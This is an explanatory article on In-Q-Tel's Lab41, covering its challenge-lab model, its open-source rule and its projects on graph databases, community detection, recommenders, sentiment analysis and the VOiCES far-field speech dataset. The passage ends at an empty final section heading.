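# Lab41: In-Q-Tel's data-science lab in Menlo Park and its open-source work

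## Why In-Q-Tel opened Lab41 and how its projects ran

Lab41 was an unclassified research lab in Menlo Park, California, where staff from US intelligence agencies worked with people from companies and universities. It studied big data, meaning data too large or varied for an organisation's ordinary databases, and later also machine learning. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves the agencies, ran the lab in the 2010s and released its software as open source. The firm later merged the lab into a larger research group, IQT Labs.

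The CIA founded In-Q-Tel (IQT) in 1999, when Silicon Valley was producing new technology faster than the government could. The firm looks for young companies whose products could serve US intelligence agencies. It invests in them, usually alongside ordinary venture capitalists, and introduces them to users inside government. Coster (2013), in *Venture capitalism for spy games*, counted 200 companies that IQT had backed, typically with $1 million to $3 million each. By 2025 the number had passed 800 and the firm was receiving about $100 million a year from taxpayers, according to German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that profit is welcome but secondary to the main goal of "pilots and adoptions", in which people in government try a product and then decide whether to use it permanently.

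### The case for a lab

In a talk at Data Gotham, a data-science conference in New York, Lab41's head, Bob Gleichauf, explained why In-Q-Tel wanted a lab (Gleichauf, 2013, *Bob Gleichauf, Lab41, In-Q-Tel (DG'13)*). He said the firm already had a process that worked. Its 70 to 80 people met 800 to 900 companies a year, matched the companies' products to government problems and handed the products over. But a special project on big data had persuaded Gleichauf, who had come from the network-equipment maker Cisco four years earlier, that handing products over was not enough.

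Gleichauf argued that big data is a problem of integrating systems. A product that grows by spreading work over more machines has to run beside older, tightly integrated systems that the agency will keep, and buying the product does not make the two work together. He had also noticed a lot of shelfware, software that an agency buys and receives but never deploys. He thought this happened because nobody had consulted the people who would have to deploy it. He and his colleagues put the argument into a short white paper. They wrote that the government would get the full return on its spending, whether on products, universities or federally funded research centres, only if it could integrate the results, and that it needed data scientists, then a new kind of employee, to do so.

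Gleichauf gave no figures for shelfware, but the complaint has some outside support. In 2001 the group Business Executives for National Security, in a review required by Congress, found the CIA slow to adopt technology that came through In-Q-Tel. According to In-Q-Tel's programme for a 2016 conference of company heads, available as The Intercept's *In-Q-Tel CEO Summit* (2016), 70 per cent of its portfolio companies' technologies eventually reach a pilot, though a product can do well in a trial and still go unused.

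Gleichauf thought the lab should be virtual, but other decision-makers wanted a building. In-Q-Tel put it in Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley, although the firm's main office was in the Washington area. The lab probably opened in late 2012 or the first half of 2013, because Gleichauf mentioned work from its first six months in the talk, which appeared online in October 2013. The 2016 conference programme lists a later leader, Sriram Chandrasekar, as a Lab41 vice president. The Belfer Center's *Todd Stavish and Ryan Lewis*, an undated seminar notice, lists another, Todd Stavish, as vice president and deputy director, and describes Lab41 as a division of In-Q-Tel Labs. Gleichauf did not give the lab's staff size or explain its name, and neither document does.

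### How a challenge ran

Gleichauf called Lab41 a "challenge lab". A challenge was a project that started from one part of a hard problem an agency had brought to the lab. Gleichauf, who had used this method in industry, deliberately left the rest loosely defined so that able people could pursue whatever turned out to matter. He also wanted to avoid work that startups, universities and large research institutions such as MITRE and Sandia already covered.

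If an agency had a problem in social-network analysis, the lab would define a narrower problem around one component, such as the database that stores who has links to whom. It then recruited full-time and part-time participants from government, companies, universities and venture capital, and paid none of them. Gleichauf described this as begging and borrowing. The lab provided a venue, computer clusters and unclassified data from open sources. The group then published its joint work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

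Gleichauf did not explain how a secret need became an unclassified project. In-Q-Tel had experience with this, and Stanford's *VC Visionaries* covers how the firm obscured top-secret information when it worked with companies. IARPA, the intelligence community's research-funding agency, does something similar. Many of its public requests pose a problem analogous to a classified gap, Defense Daily reported. Lab41 may well have worked the same way, though this is an inference from the practices of In-Q-Tel and IARPA.

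### Open source as an answer to ownership

Lab41 set one intellectual property rule for the companies, universities and government agencies that wrote code together there. Negotiating ownership separately for each project could easily have taken longer than the project. Under the rule, anything participants said or did in the lab, including in its email discussions, was shared intellectual property, and anything they made as part of the group went on GitHub. Participants therefore knew in advance what they would be giving away, and they could bring proprietary technology while keeping parts of it to themselves.

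People need a licence to use code that someone else has published. Lab41's GitHub page lists 69 repositories (separate stores of code or data). Of the ten most recently updated, six carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code, including commercially, and includes a grant of patent rights from the contributors. The listing shows no licence for the other four, so their ownership looks less settled than Gleichauf's rule implied.

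When the CIA launched its own laboratory, CIA Labs, in September 2020, it noted that federal lab status enables officers to obtain patents (CIA, 2020). Lab41's participants, by contrast, gave up the right a patent provides to exclude others from their joint inventions.

### The data-loading project

Gleichauf's main example of a challenge was a project on "extract, transform, load", which means taking data out of its sources, converting it to a usable form and loading it into a system where analysts can work on it. The lab expected the project to last six months but stopped it after four weeks.

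By then the group had broken the problem into several parts. It thought it could solve one that nobody was addressing in the open literature or at any company it knew of. But the lab had also discovered three startups working in secret on much of the rest. So it closed the project and introduced the sponsors, who came from one agency, to the startups. In-Q-Tel could then follow its usual process for finding and funding companies. Gleichauf concluded that an organisation should not keep a project going merely because it has already assigned people to it.

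Ending the project early was a sensible use of the participants' time, since five more months would mostly have gone into rebuilding what others already had. But it sent the agency back to the pipeline that Gleichauf had just called insufficient, and the startups' products could go unused like any others. After a month's work on the problem, the sponsors arguably knew better what to ask for, which may have been the main benefit. Gleichauf did not name the agency or the startups, or report whether In-Q-Tel invested or whether the agency ever used the products.

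### Sending agency staff to California

Gleichauf hoped to produce more than software. Agency employees came to the lab for three weeks or a month, or for a series of three-week stints over six months, and then went back to their jobs. He thought they would return with industry contacts they could phone or email when they got stuck, and with first-hand knowledge of how work gets done at a company like Amazon or at a young analytics firm.

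The second matters because of a kind of colleague Gleichauf expected his audience to recognise, who has been there fifteen years and tells every meeting what cannot be done. Someone back from Menlo Park could answer that a company in California was already doing it. He hoped that enough people returning from the lab would amount to a slow insurrection of data scientists and analysts inside the agencies.

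The theory is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. Gleichauf didn't say how many people had rotated through or give an example of anyone who had gone home and changed a practice, though that is unsurprising after about six months. The closest support comes from one of In-Q-Tel's investments. German describes how a self-flying communications blimp made by a company called Altaeros tore apart at a demonstration. The government customer, which had people watching, suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked. This suggests that direct contact between agency staff and engineers can solve a problem. But it is a single case told by In-Q-Tel's own chief of staff, and in it the agency's knowledge helped the company, whereas the rotation was meant to bring knowledge back to the agencies.

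Expert opinion broadly supports Gleichauf. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) counted networks of outside researchers among the government assets from which the intelligence community should draw more. That does not establish whether three weeks in Menlo Park builds such a network, or whether any effect lasts once participants return to their old offices. Agencies may well also have sent people who were already inclined to do things differently, in which case even a visible change afterwards would be weak evidence for the lab's effect.

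### How far public data can stand in

The lab's use of unclassified data let outsiders take part, but it also meant that the lab did not work directly with the data the agencies cared about. Alexander Gude, a Lab41 data scientist, described this compromise in KDnuggets' *9 Must-Have Datasets for Investigating Recommender Systems* (2016), which he wrote during a project on software that recommends items to users. He said the lab would ideally go to each organisation and build a system on its data, but there were far more organisations than lab members, and most would hesitate to show their data to outsiders. The lab instead collected enough public data sets that any user might find one resembling their own.

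The public data sets differed widely in density, the share of possible user-item pairs for which the data holds a rating or some other interaction. Density was 31.5 per cent in a collection of joke ratings, 0.0041 per cent in a collection of book ratings and 0.0015 per cent for edits to Wikipedia. A method that works when people have rated a third of the items may fail when they have rated almost none. An agency that knew the density of its own data could look up the results for the public set closest in density without disclosing why it wanted them.

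This only helps an agency that can describe its data, and Gleichauf's account suggests that many could not. He said government data often arrives in awkward forms, with its content and structure unknown. Public research data usually comes with documentation. Gude was most hopeful about the messier public datasets, which he thought would most resemble real-world data. In OpenStreetMap, for instance, contributors can label an object on the map with any words they like, so even choosing which labels to use is a problem. His guess is reasonable, but neither he nor Gleichauf reported running the same method on a public dataset and then on an agency's own data, which would settle the question.

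Public data can show whether a database copes with a billion records, since that is mostly a matter of size, but whether a method picks out the right person or document depends on what the records contain. Agencies could in principle have sent anonymised versions of their real data. Gleichauf distrusted that approach because preliminary work had suggested to him that joining anonymised data from different sources could produce artefacts or unreliable results.

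### What the lab wanted to build

Gleichauf's technical complaint was that querying a large body of data took too long. His example was an analyst at a retail chain who waits overnight for a data cube, a table of figures prepared in advance for a particular kind of question. If the cube is wrong, the analyst waits another night. Gleichauf wanted a workspace for analysis to be ready in the time it takes to fetch a cup of coffee, and he wanted analysts to be able to set up several at once. His model was Google search, where each search takes so little time that a person can start with a bad question and reach a good answer five questions later. In practice this meant cutting a 40-hour process to under ten minutes, making it at least 240 times faster. He said the lab had done work like that, but gave no details.

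Loading was also slow, and an analyst might wait a week or two while others described and formatted new data. Gleichauf proposed to bring data in "like dust", as small pieces that carry little more than an address and a note of where they came from. Programs would add descriptions later and revise them as needed. He wanted an addressing scheme that borrowed from the domain name system, the internet's directory for finding machines by name, so that separate databases would behave like one global directory. One early project, Hemlock, had the same aim but a more conventional design. Lab41's instructions for it describe a central store for the data and metadata of every registered system, with a search index on top. It was meant to spare users from having to know how each source was organised, while each source kept its own access controls.

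When agencies told Gleichauf that they had 300 analysts, he answered that they should design for 300,000 automated agents, a thousand working for each analyst, that would prune data or speed up its processing. He had worked in network security, where botnets, large groups of hijacked computers under one controller, were among the hardest things to defend against, and he wanted to use the same form of organisation for analysis. A system designed for 300 people would not cope with that many agents, because 300,000 programs reading and writing the same data constantly compete for access to it, which 300 people rarely do.

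The last aim was to treat data as graphs, made up of nodes (people, pages, machines) and edges (the links between them). Gleichauf compared the government's position to walking into a maze, because many of its analysts had to discover the structure of their data first, whereas engineers at Twitter already knew theirs and worked on speed. Following links from one node to the next is a natural way to discover that structure. Gleichauf wanted graph databases that could handle billions of nodes and many more edges, and the lab pursued this goal with its graph software, Dendrite.

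The lab did not have the data to test at that size, so it used synthetic Kronecker graphs. The method starts with a small table of the probabilities that one node links to another, then repeatedly replaces each entry with a copy of the original table multiplied by that entry. If the first table covers two nodes, each round doubles the number, and after 29 rounds the table describes 2^30 nodes, or about a billion. A graph made this way contains no secrets and can be as large as the test requires. It can show whether a database keeps up, but it is a poor test of whether an analyst would find anything, because its only patterns come from the starting table.

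## Software for graphs, recommendations and text, and the Gab41 blog

### Dendrite

Lab41 built Dendrite to let analysts explore the enormous graphs that Gleichauf had in mind. It ran in a web browser, so analysts did not have to write programs for a cluster of computers. They could analyse and edit a graph, keep successive versions of it and share it with colleagues.

Behind its web page, Dendrite used several existing programs, because small and large queries about a graph need different software. Titan, a database that spreads a graph over many machines, stored the nodes and edges. According to *Scalable Graph Processing* (2012), a comparison on a software blog, Titan works best with many short queries that each start at one node and explore the area around it. One such query would find the companies linked to a particular person.

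Ranking every node by importance takes much more computation. PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes link to it. Each score depends on the others, so the program has to go over the whole graph repeatedly until the scores settle. Dendrite had GraphLab and Faunus for analysis across a cluster, and Jung, a Java library, for graphs that fit in one machine's memory. According to O'Reilly's *Improving options for unlocking your graph data*, people mostly used such tools to make recommendations and to find influential users, communities and fraud.

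A newcomer could try Dendrite on one machine with a small built-in database. A very large graph needed a Hadoop cluster (many machines that store and process data together), a separate search server and, for GraphLab, another cluster that the Dendrite server could log in to without a password. Gleichauf thought agencies lacked people for this kind of integration work. Lab41 gave no timings in its notes on the software, so it is unclear how close Dendrite came to handling billions of nodes.

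Dendrite was also hard to maintain because it did not work with the standard versions of Titan and Faunus. Users first had to download and compile Lab41's modified copies, which the lab had apparently adapted to the second generation of Hadoop. To keep both copies up to date, Lab41 would have to bring over each later fix from the originals and check that it still worked with the modifications.

Development of the original Faunus and Titan then stopped. The last change to the original Faunus code dates from September 2014, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The database company DataStax bought Aurelius, the firm behind Titan, according to an October 2015 post that Durusau reproduced in *Another Word For It*. Other developers later continued Titan's code as JanusGraph, which Waples (2017) introduced as "the new TitanDB fork" in *Visualizing JanusGraph*. To keep Dendrite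 current, the lab would have had to move its changes to JanusGraph and find a substitute for Faunus.

### Circulo and the trouble with communities

Analysts use community detection to find groups of nodes in a graph that are more densely linked to each other than to the rest. Lab41 started *Circulo* as a place for newcomers to learn about community detection, because it had found no single good one. The lab's *Market Survey* tabulates 22 algorithms, with running times for many of them. Running time matters because some algorithms are too slow for large graphs. The time for the Girvan-Newman algorithm grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the square of the number of edges, so a graph with a million nodes and ten million edges would need around 10^20 steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second.

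Lab41 then built software in four parts for comparing the algorithms. The first downloads datasets and converts them into graphs. The second runs the algorithms in parallel and adjusts each one to the graph, for instance by specifying whether links have a direction or a strength. The third computes metrics for the resulting groups, and the fourth compares results, such as accuracy against running time, across algorithms or datasets. Lab41 built the software on igraph, a mature graph library that already included several of the algorithms.

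For example, a network of six people, A to F, might consist of two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a single link between C and D. The loaded graph has six nodes and seven edges. Girvan-Newman counts how many shortest paths between pairs of people run along each edge. The C–D link carries nine, one for each pair of people in different triangles, and no other edge carries more than four. The algorithm removes the busiest edge first, so it cuts C–D and leaves the two triangles as communities.

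The metrics come next. Yang and Leskovec (2012), in *Defining and Evaluating Network Communities based on Ground-truth*, give the standard definitions. Density is the number of edges inside a group divided by the number there could be. A group of three has three possible edges and each triangle has them all, so its density is 3/3 = 1. Expansion is the number of edges leaving the group divided by the number of nodes in it, here 1/3. (The survey describes expansion correctly in words, but the formula beside it is the one for a different metric, the cut ratio, and would give 1/9.)

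Suppose C and D are managers, the other four are their staff, and someone checks the algorithm's answer against a list of job titles.

| Group | Edges inside | Edges leaving | Density | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each triangle | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Managers (C, D) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff (A, B, E, F) | 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The job titles are accurate, but grouping by them scores badly. It also scores badly on modularity, which rates a whole grouping at once. Modularity is the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the edges were placed at random and each node kept its number of links. The triangles score 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, and the job titles score about −0.08. An algorithm that looks for high modularity will choose the triangles, because the links in this graph reflect team membership and have little to do with rank.

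The same thing happens in real data. Researchers often test algorithms on a network of 34 members of a karate club that split into two factions, and count an algorithm as successful if it recovers the factions. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) showed in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that under one common statistical model, the most likely division of the club separates leaders from followers instead. They also proved that the same graph could have come from different processes, each with its own true groups, so the links alone are not enough to determine which grouping is right.

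In *Community detection in networks*, Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014) ran a range of algorithms on large networks with known groups, such as social networks whose members had joined interest groups. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, agreement between the algorithms' groups and the known ones rarely rose above 0.3 on the large networks and fell below 0.1 for some, though it was much higher for Amazon's product network. An algorithm could do well at its own task and still miss the known groups. In a map of the networks that make up the internet, the algorithm found a grouping with a modularity of 0.52, compared with 0.38 for grouping by country.

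Yang and Leskovec were more hopeful. They studied 230 networks and treated the groups that members had joined, or similar categories, as the correct groups. Of the 13 metrics they compared, the two that best identified these groups were conductance, which measures how much of a group's linking points outside it, and the share of members who belong to a triangle within the group. Their result does not really conflict with that of Hric and colleagues, because even the best metric can miss most of the groups. Lab41 knew of the difficulty. Its survey cites Yang and Leskovec and recommends a 2013 paper on problems with validating community detection.

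An intelligence analyst who finds a tightly linked group in a set of phone records therefore can't tell from a high score whether it is a family, an office or something of real interest. Circulo's plan to compare algorithms on particular types of dataset was still a good one. Peel and colleagues proved that no algorithm beats the others when accuracy is averaged over every possible problem, so it is more useful to ask which one suits a given kind of graph. Lab41 gave no findings of its own in its description of the software. Later Python libraries offer dozens of these algorithms through a single interface and have made a tool like Circulo largely unnecessary.

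### Hermes

Lab41 made a similar comparison of recommender systems in *Hermes*. These systems suggest items to users based on past behaviour. Some recommend what people with similar histories liked, while others compare descriptions of the items. Hermes ran several algorithms on a variety of datasets to help an organisation choose one for a new application. The lab was especially interested in helping programmers and data scientists find data, tools and code.

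Lab41 built a dataset from public Python code. As Gude explained in KDnuggets, the lab treated a programmer's edits to a file as a sign of interest, and described each file by the libraries it imports and the functions it calls. A recommender could then point programmers to files like those they had already worked on. Edits are a doubtful sign of interest, though, since people often edit a file because it is broken.

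Later research supports the idea behind Hermes. *Informed Dataset Selection with Algorithm Performance Spaces* (2024) tested five algorithms and found that one, RP3beta, performed up to 45 per cent better on fairly sparse datasets of moderate size, but was least effective on denser and slightly larger ones. Lab41 provided charts for viewing Hermes's results in a browser, but its project page has no figures, so it does not show which algorithms performed best.

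Researchers now have better tools for such comparisons. The *Elliot* framework (Anelli et al., 2021) computes 36 metrics, including measures of bias and fairness, and tests whether the difference between two systems could be due to chance. Its developers were still updating it in January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms.

### Sentiment in three languages

Lab41's *sunny-side-up* compared ways of telling whether a short text is positive or negative. The lab worked with social-media posts in English, Arabic and Chinese, and tried simple classifiers and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

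Labelling millions of training posts by hand would be expensive, so for English and Arabic the lab used the emoticons and emoji in posts as sentiment labels. It had 1.6 million English posts and 2.1 million Arabic posts, and it trained on 80 per cent of each set and kept the rest for testing. A system trained this way learns to predict the emoticon, but people also attach smiling faces to sarcastic remarks. The lab therefore built a tool for surveying people about Arabic tweets through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The tool turned each tweet into a picture so that workers could not paste the text into a translation program. The Chinese data consisted of deleted or censored posts, and Lab41 did not explain how it had labelled their sentiment.

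One approach started from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, arranged so that similar words get similar lists. The lab used Word2Vec to learn a 200-number list for each word from the words that appear near it. Seemingly minor choices greatly changed the size of the vocabulary. Keeping every Chinese word produced a vocabulary of 31 million words and a 56-gigabyte file. Dropping words that appeared fewer than ten times cut this to 2.5 million words and 4.6 gigabytes. In Arabic, one program for splitting text into words produced a vocabulary of 1.5 million words, and another just under a million.

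Another approach processed text as characters instead of splitting it into words. It followed a design by Zhang and LeCun, in which a neural network reads up to 1,014 characters, each one of 67 symbols. Six layers detect longer and longer patterns of characters, and further layers turn these into a score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). The lab also tried a network that reads a sequence in order and retains information from earlier parts of it.

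Lab41 listed its models and datasets in detail but gave no accuracy figures. In a Stanford report on the same collection of English tweets, Cai reached an F1 score of 0.853, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of positive tweets found. Cai had experimented with very deep networks and with BERT, a Google model that learns from a large body of general text before it sees any tweets. Models like BERT largely replaced the practice of training separate word embeddings and a network for each task. Today's general-purpose language models can often classify tweets from a written instruction, with no labelled tweets.

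### Packaging the tools

These projects all needed a working set of analysis tools, which could take days to install on a cluster. Lab41 released its own set-up as ipython-spark-docker. It used Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run so that it behaves the same way on different machines. One container ran the master program of Spark, a system for dividing a calculation among many computers, and others ran the workers. Another let the analyst type code and see the results in a web browser. The set-up included common Python packages for statistics, machine learning, text and graphs.

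Lab41 advised users to keep their data outside the containers by connecting to a separate Hadoop cluster, because containers are meant to be thrown away and anything stored only inside one can be lost with it.

This was close to what Gleichauf wanted, a workspace ready in the time it takes to fetch coffee. A user could start each part with a single command, but only after someone had set up the Hadoop cluster, entered the names of its machines and created security keys. That speed was therefore realistic for an analyst's second workspace but much less so for the first. Ready-made containers now handle most of this setup, and Jupyter Docker Stacks' *Image Specifics* covers two that combine Spark with the browser-based notebooks that grew out of IPython.

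### Gab41

Gab41 was Lab41's public technical blog. The lab's data scientists wrote for it, often in the middle of a project. The Hermes team, for example, wrote six posts between December 2015 and March 2016, including one on why accuracy is not all that matters in a recommender and another on making embeddings of source code.

Of ten posts that Lab41 listed in its *mediumblog*, some report on projects, including work on cars and audio. Others are tutorials, such as an explanation of Word2Vec in terms of matrices and an introduction to batch normalisation, a technique for making neural networks easier to train. The posts also give practical advice on using Docker and on automatically checking code before it enters a shared repository.

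The blog made the software easier to understand, because a code repository usually includes installation instructions but little about why the program was built that way. For ipython-spark-docker, Lab41 referred readers to two blog posts for the motivation and technical details. Gab41 probably also helped with recruitment, since the lab did not pay its participants and had to interest them in the work.

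Staff also summarised research papers for a deep-learning reading group. In 2016 KDnuggets, a news site for data scientists, republished four of the summaries and Gude's post on datasets. Three of the papers were about image recognition. One presented SqueezeNet, a network that matched the accuracy of the well-known AlexNet with a fiftieth of the parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns.

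The fourth summary, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Reading Group* (2016), explained skip-thought vectors, which extend the idea of Word2Vec from words to sentences. An encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder uses the list to predict the sentences before and after it. Those neighboring sentences are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The posts explained other people's research in plain terms and did not report new results from the lab.

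### Nine datasets for recommenders

Gude's post of February 2016 was more original. It grew out of Hermes and compared datasets by size, type of rating and density. As a formula:

density = ratings / (users × items)

MovieLens 1M, a collection of film ratings from the University of Minnesota, has 6,040 users, 3,883 films and 1,000,209 ratings. If every user had rated every film, there would be 23,453,320 ratings, so the density is about 4.26 per cent. Gude has this figure in his table but 4.6 per cent in his text, which is evidently a slip.

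Density depends heavily on the number of items. The average MovieLens 1M user has rated about 166 films and the average Jester user only about 47 jokes, but Jester is more than seven times as dense because it contains just 150 jokes. Larger collections also tend to be sparser. MovieLens 20M has 20 times as many ratings as the 1M version, but it has 23 times as many users and seven times as many films, so it is only about an eighth as dense.

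Gude also pointed out that a few users rate many items and most rate a few, which the average doesn't show. Two datasets with equal density can therefore pose quite different problems. Every user in one may have left enough ratings to learn from, while most users in the other may have left almost none.

The nine datasets come from seven collections, since MovieLens appears in three sizes. Two of the less conventional ones that most interested Gude appear in the table only as small subsets. The map data covers Azerbaijan, with 231 users, and the code data covers Django, a Python project, with 790. These subsets are rather small to support conclusions about a large organisation, which may have tens of thousands of staff and many unrelated projects. *Datasets for recommender systems* (Polatidis, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) is a much newer guide to choosing datasets.

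## Research on noisy speech and on matching vehicles

Lab41 built a dataset for speech research with SRI International, a research institute also in Menlo Park, and released it in 2018. The dataset, VOiCES (Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings), contains speech recorded by distant microphones in noisy rooms.

### The gap in speech data

Far-field speech is speech recorded far enough from the speaker that the microphone also picks up echoes and background noise. Most public speech collections were recorded close to the speaker's mouth, so researchers who wanted far-field speech usually simulated it. Their software added noise to a clean recording, along with weaker, delayed copies of the sound to imitate echoes off the walls.

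Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018) argued in *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* that such simulations do not represent real rooms accurately, and that systems trained with them still do worse on speech recorded in natural conditions. Existing datasets of real far-field speech often had few speakers. Speech data in general tended to be expensive, but VOiCES is free, even for commercial use.

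In-Q-Tel's government contacts had some influence on the choice of SRI as a partner. Todd Stavish, by then at IQT Labs, recalled in *VOiCES*, SRI's article on the project, that "government partners" had praised SRI's work on audio and data collection. He did not say whether any agency had asked for the dataset.

### How the team recorded it

The team took 3,903 passages, about 15 hours of speech, from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings. The passages came from 300 readers, half of them women, with at least three minutes from each. The team played the whole set through a loudspeaker in two furnished rooms, one about 3.7 by 2.7 metres and the other about 5.7 by 4 metres. Each room had four rounds, one with no added noise and one each with television, music and babble. The babble was a mix of nine voices from recordings of US government meetings.

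Twelve microphones recorded each session simultaneously. The nearest were on the table in the smaller room, about a metre in front of the loudspeaker, and the farthest were across the larger room, nearly six metres away. Others were behind the loudspeaker, behind obstructions or hanging from the ceiling. A motorised platform turned the loudspeaker ten degrees every hour, through a total of 180 degrees, to imitate people moving their heads. The team shuffled the passages so that no reader's voice always came from the same angle.

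Because the team played recordings instead of inviting people to talk, it had an exact transcript and a clean original for every passage, and researchers can compare the same sentence across rooms, microphones and noises.

The published sizes of VOiCES differ because the dataset grew. Originally, 15 hours of speech were played four times in each of two rooms, which makes 120 hours per microphone, or 1,440 hours for twelve. Richey and colleagues give the number of files as both 374,688 and 347,688. The first is right, because 3,903 × 4 × 2 × 12 = 374,688. The team later added two rooms with 20 microphones each. According to IQT Labs' *Dataset Description*, the full version has 256 recordings of each passage, or 999,168 in total. Recording 15 hours of speech 256 times makes 3,840 hours, which matches the "more than 3800 hours" that SRI reports.

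All of those hours repeat the same 15 hours of reading, so VOiCES is much richer in acoustic conditions than in voices or words.

### How SRI's systems did

Richey and colleagues ran two of SRI's existing systems on recordings from the first two rooms. One transcribed the speech and was measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The other judged whether two recordings came from the same person and was measured by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts different speakers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the same speaker.

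| Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Word error rate (%) | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 41.7 | 9.3 | – |
| Distant microphone, no added noise | 23.6 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| With television | 22.2 | 27.6 | 19.3 |
| With music | 19.2 | 29.3 | 19.2 |
| With babble | 18.4 | 33.0 | 20.9 |

The word error rates come from the smaller room, with the loudspeaker facing the microphones on the table. Even without added noise, distance roughly doubled the errors. SRI trained the system on 500 hours of speech and included a second copy of each recording with artificial echo, so simulated echo had not solved the problem. This fits the team's argument for real recordings but does not prove it, because SRI did not train a second system on real far-field speech for comparison.

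The loudness of the noise explains only part of the increase in errors. Television lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.4 decibels and added 8.6 percentage points to the word error rate, while music lowered the ratio by 4.4 decibels and added 10.3 points. The comparison is rough because the two measurements cover different sets of recordings. Television probably caused so many errors for its loudness because it contains speech, which the system may transcribe by mistake. Babble, which is all speech, caused the most errors, but it also came from three loudspeakers instead of one, so the results do not separate the effect of the voices from that of the loudspeakers' placement.

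Speaker recognition suffered more from distance than from background noise. The system's equal error rate was 5.72 per cent on clean speech. When it compared clean originals with distant recordings made without added noise, the rate in the smaller room was 10.7 per cent at the nearest microphones, 13.0 per cent at the middle ones and 15.1 per cent across the room. In the larger room, the rates were 10.9, 13.2 and 16.6 per cent. The figures in the table come from a harder test, in which the system was given each voice as recorded by a nearby microphone in one room and had to recognise it from all the microphones in the other. Babble added only 3.7 percentage points to the already high error rate in that test.

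### The 2019 challenge

SRI and Lab41 then used VOiCES for a public competition, the VOiCES from a Distance Challenge, tied to the speech-research conference Interspeech 2019. They had prepared for it by leaving 100 of the 300 readers out of the first public release.

*The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (Nandwana, Van Hout and colleagues, 2019) set one task in transcription and one in speaker recognition. Each had a fixed condition, in which all teams trained on the same data, and an open condition, in which they could add their own. The fixed condition makes it easier to tell whether a team did better because of its method or because it had more data. For transcription, the fixed training set was 80 hours of LibriSpeech from readers who do not appear in VOiCES. Even in the open condition, teams could not use the rest of LibriSpeech, because it might include the test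 passages.

The test recordings were new to the teams, and the organisers warned that the rooms and microphones used might make them harder to process. Teams had a week to run their systems and could not listen to the recordings.

Word error rate decided the transcription task. For speaker recognition, the organisers used a cost that weighs missed matches against false alarms. They assumed that only one comparison in a hundred involves the right person and that both kinds of error are equally bad. After scaling, the formula becomes:

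cost = miss rate + 99 × false-alarm rate

A system that rejects everyone misses every match and scores 1. One that misses 20 per cent of real matches and accepts one stranger in a thousand scores 0.20 + 0.099, or about 0.30. The weighting suits a search for one voice among many recordings, where false alarms can outnumber real matches even at a low false-alarm rate.

*The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019* (Nandwana, van Hout and colleagues, 2019) reports that 60 teams signed up for the challenge and 24 took part in the evaluation. In a later analysis of the same title, Nandwana, Lomnitz and colleagues (2020) reported that 21 organisations submitted 58 valid speaker-recognition systems. About a dozen papers from the challenge appeared at the conference, a good number for a dataset less than two years old.

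In *Analysis of BUT Submission in Far-Field Scenarios of VOiCES 2019 Challenge*, Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2019) reached an equal error rate of 5.25 per cent with their best single system and 4.87 per cent by combining three. At its best setting, the combination had a detection cost of 0.34, which a system could get by, for example, accepting one stranger in a thousand and missing 24 per cent of real matches. These error rates are far below SRI's 2018 figures, although the test recordings were different. Distance still mattered, since Matějka and colleagues reported that the error rate had fallen to 1.65 per cent on a 2016 speaker-recognition challenge.

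Much of the progress came from switching to neural networks. SRI's 2018 system used i-vectors, an older statistical way to summarise a voice. Snyder, Villalba and colleagues (2019), in *The JHU Speaker Recognition System for the VOiCES 2019 Challenge*, used x-vectors, in which a neural network turns a recording of any length into an embedding that represents the speaker. A second program then judges whether two embeddings belong to the same person. Nearly all the speaker-recognition entries used neural embeddings, according to *Deep Speaker Embeddings for Far-Field Speaker Recognition on Short Utterances* (2020). Some teams also removed echo from the audio or altered their training data to resemble the test conditions. The rules allowed them to add noise and simulated room echo to clean speech. VOiCES was meant to improve on this practice, but the practice remained useful for training, and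 VOiCES was used mainly for testing.

### Later research

Researchers still use the VOiCES dataset. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) compared eleven current transcription systems on dictated messages and used VOiCES for a noise test with many speakers. They used 100 recordings in each of four conditions: clean speech, a far microphone alone, a far microphone with babble, and a far microphone with television.

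Mansoor and colleagues found that systems with similar error rates can fail in very different ways. In their own recordings of one reader, commercial systems from Zoom and OpenAI had nearly equal error rates on quiet speech (7.4 and 7.3 per cent). On whispered speech, OpenAI's rate rose to 8.8 per cent and Zoom's to 34.7 per cent, mostly because Zoom's system left out 28 per cent of the words. An analyst searching transcripts for a name might still find it if it was misspelt, but not if the system had left out the sentence. The 2018 baselines for VOiCES give only a combined rate for all errors.

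Other recent work weakens the original case against simulation. *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark from the acoustic-simulation company Treble Technologies and the AI company Hugging Face, compares measured and simulated versions of the same office lab. Word error rates in the two agreed to within about 1.7 percentage points on average. Treble has an interest in that result, which covers only one room and relies on far more detailed simulation than most researchers used in 2018. But it suggests that researchers can now use simulated rooms for much of the testing that SRI and Lab41 had to do in real ones. Noise remains a serious problem. Across current systems in the same benchmark, the average word error rate rose from 4.4 per cent for close speech to 41.3 per cent for distant speech in heavy noise.

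### What playback leaves out

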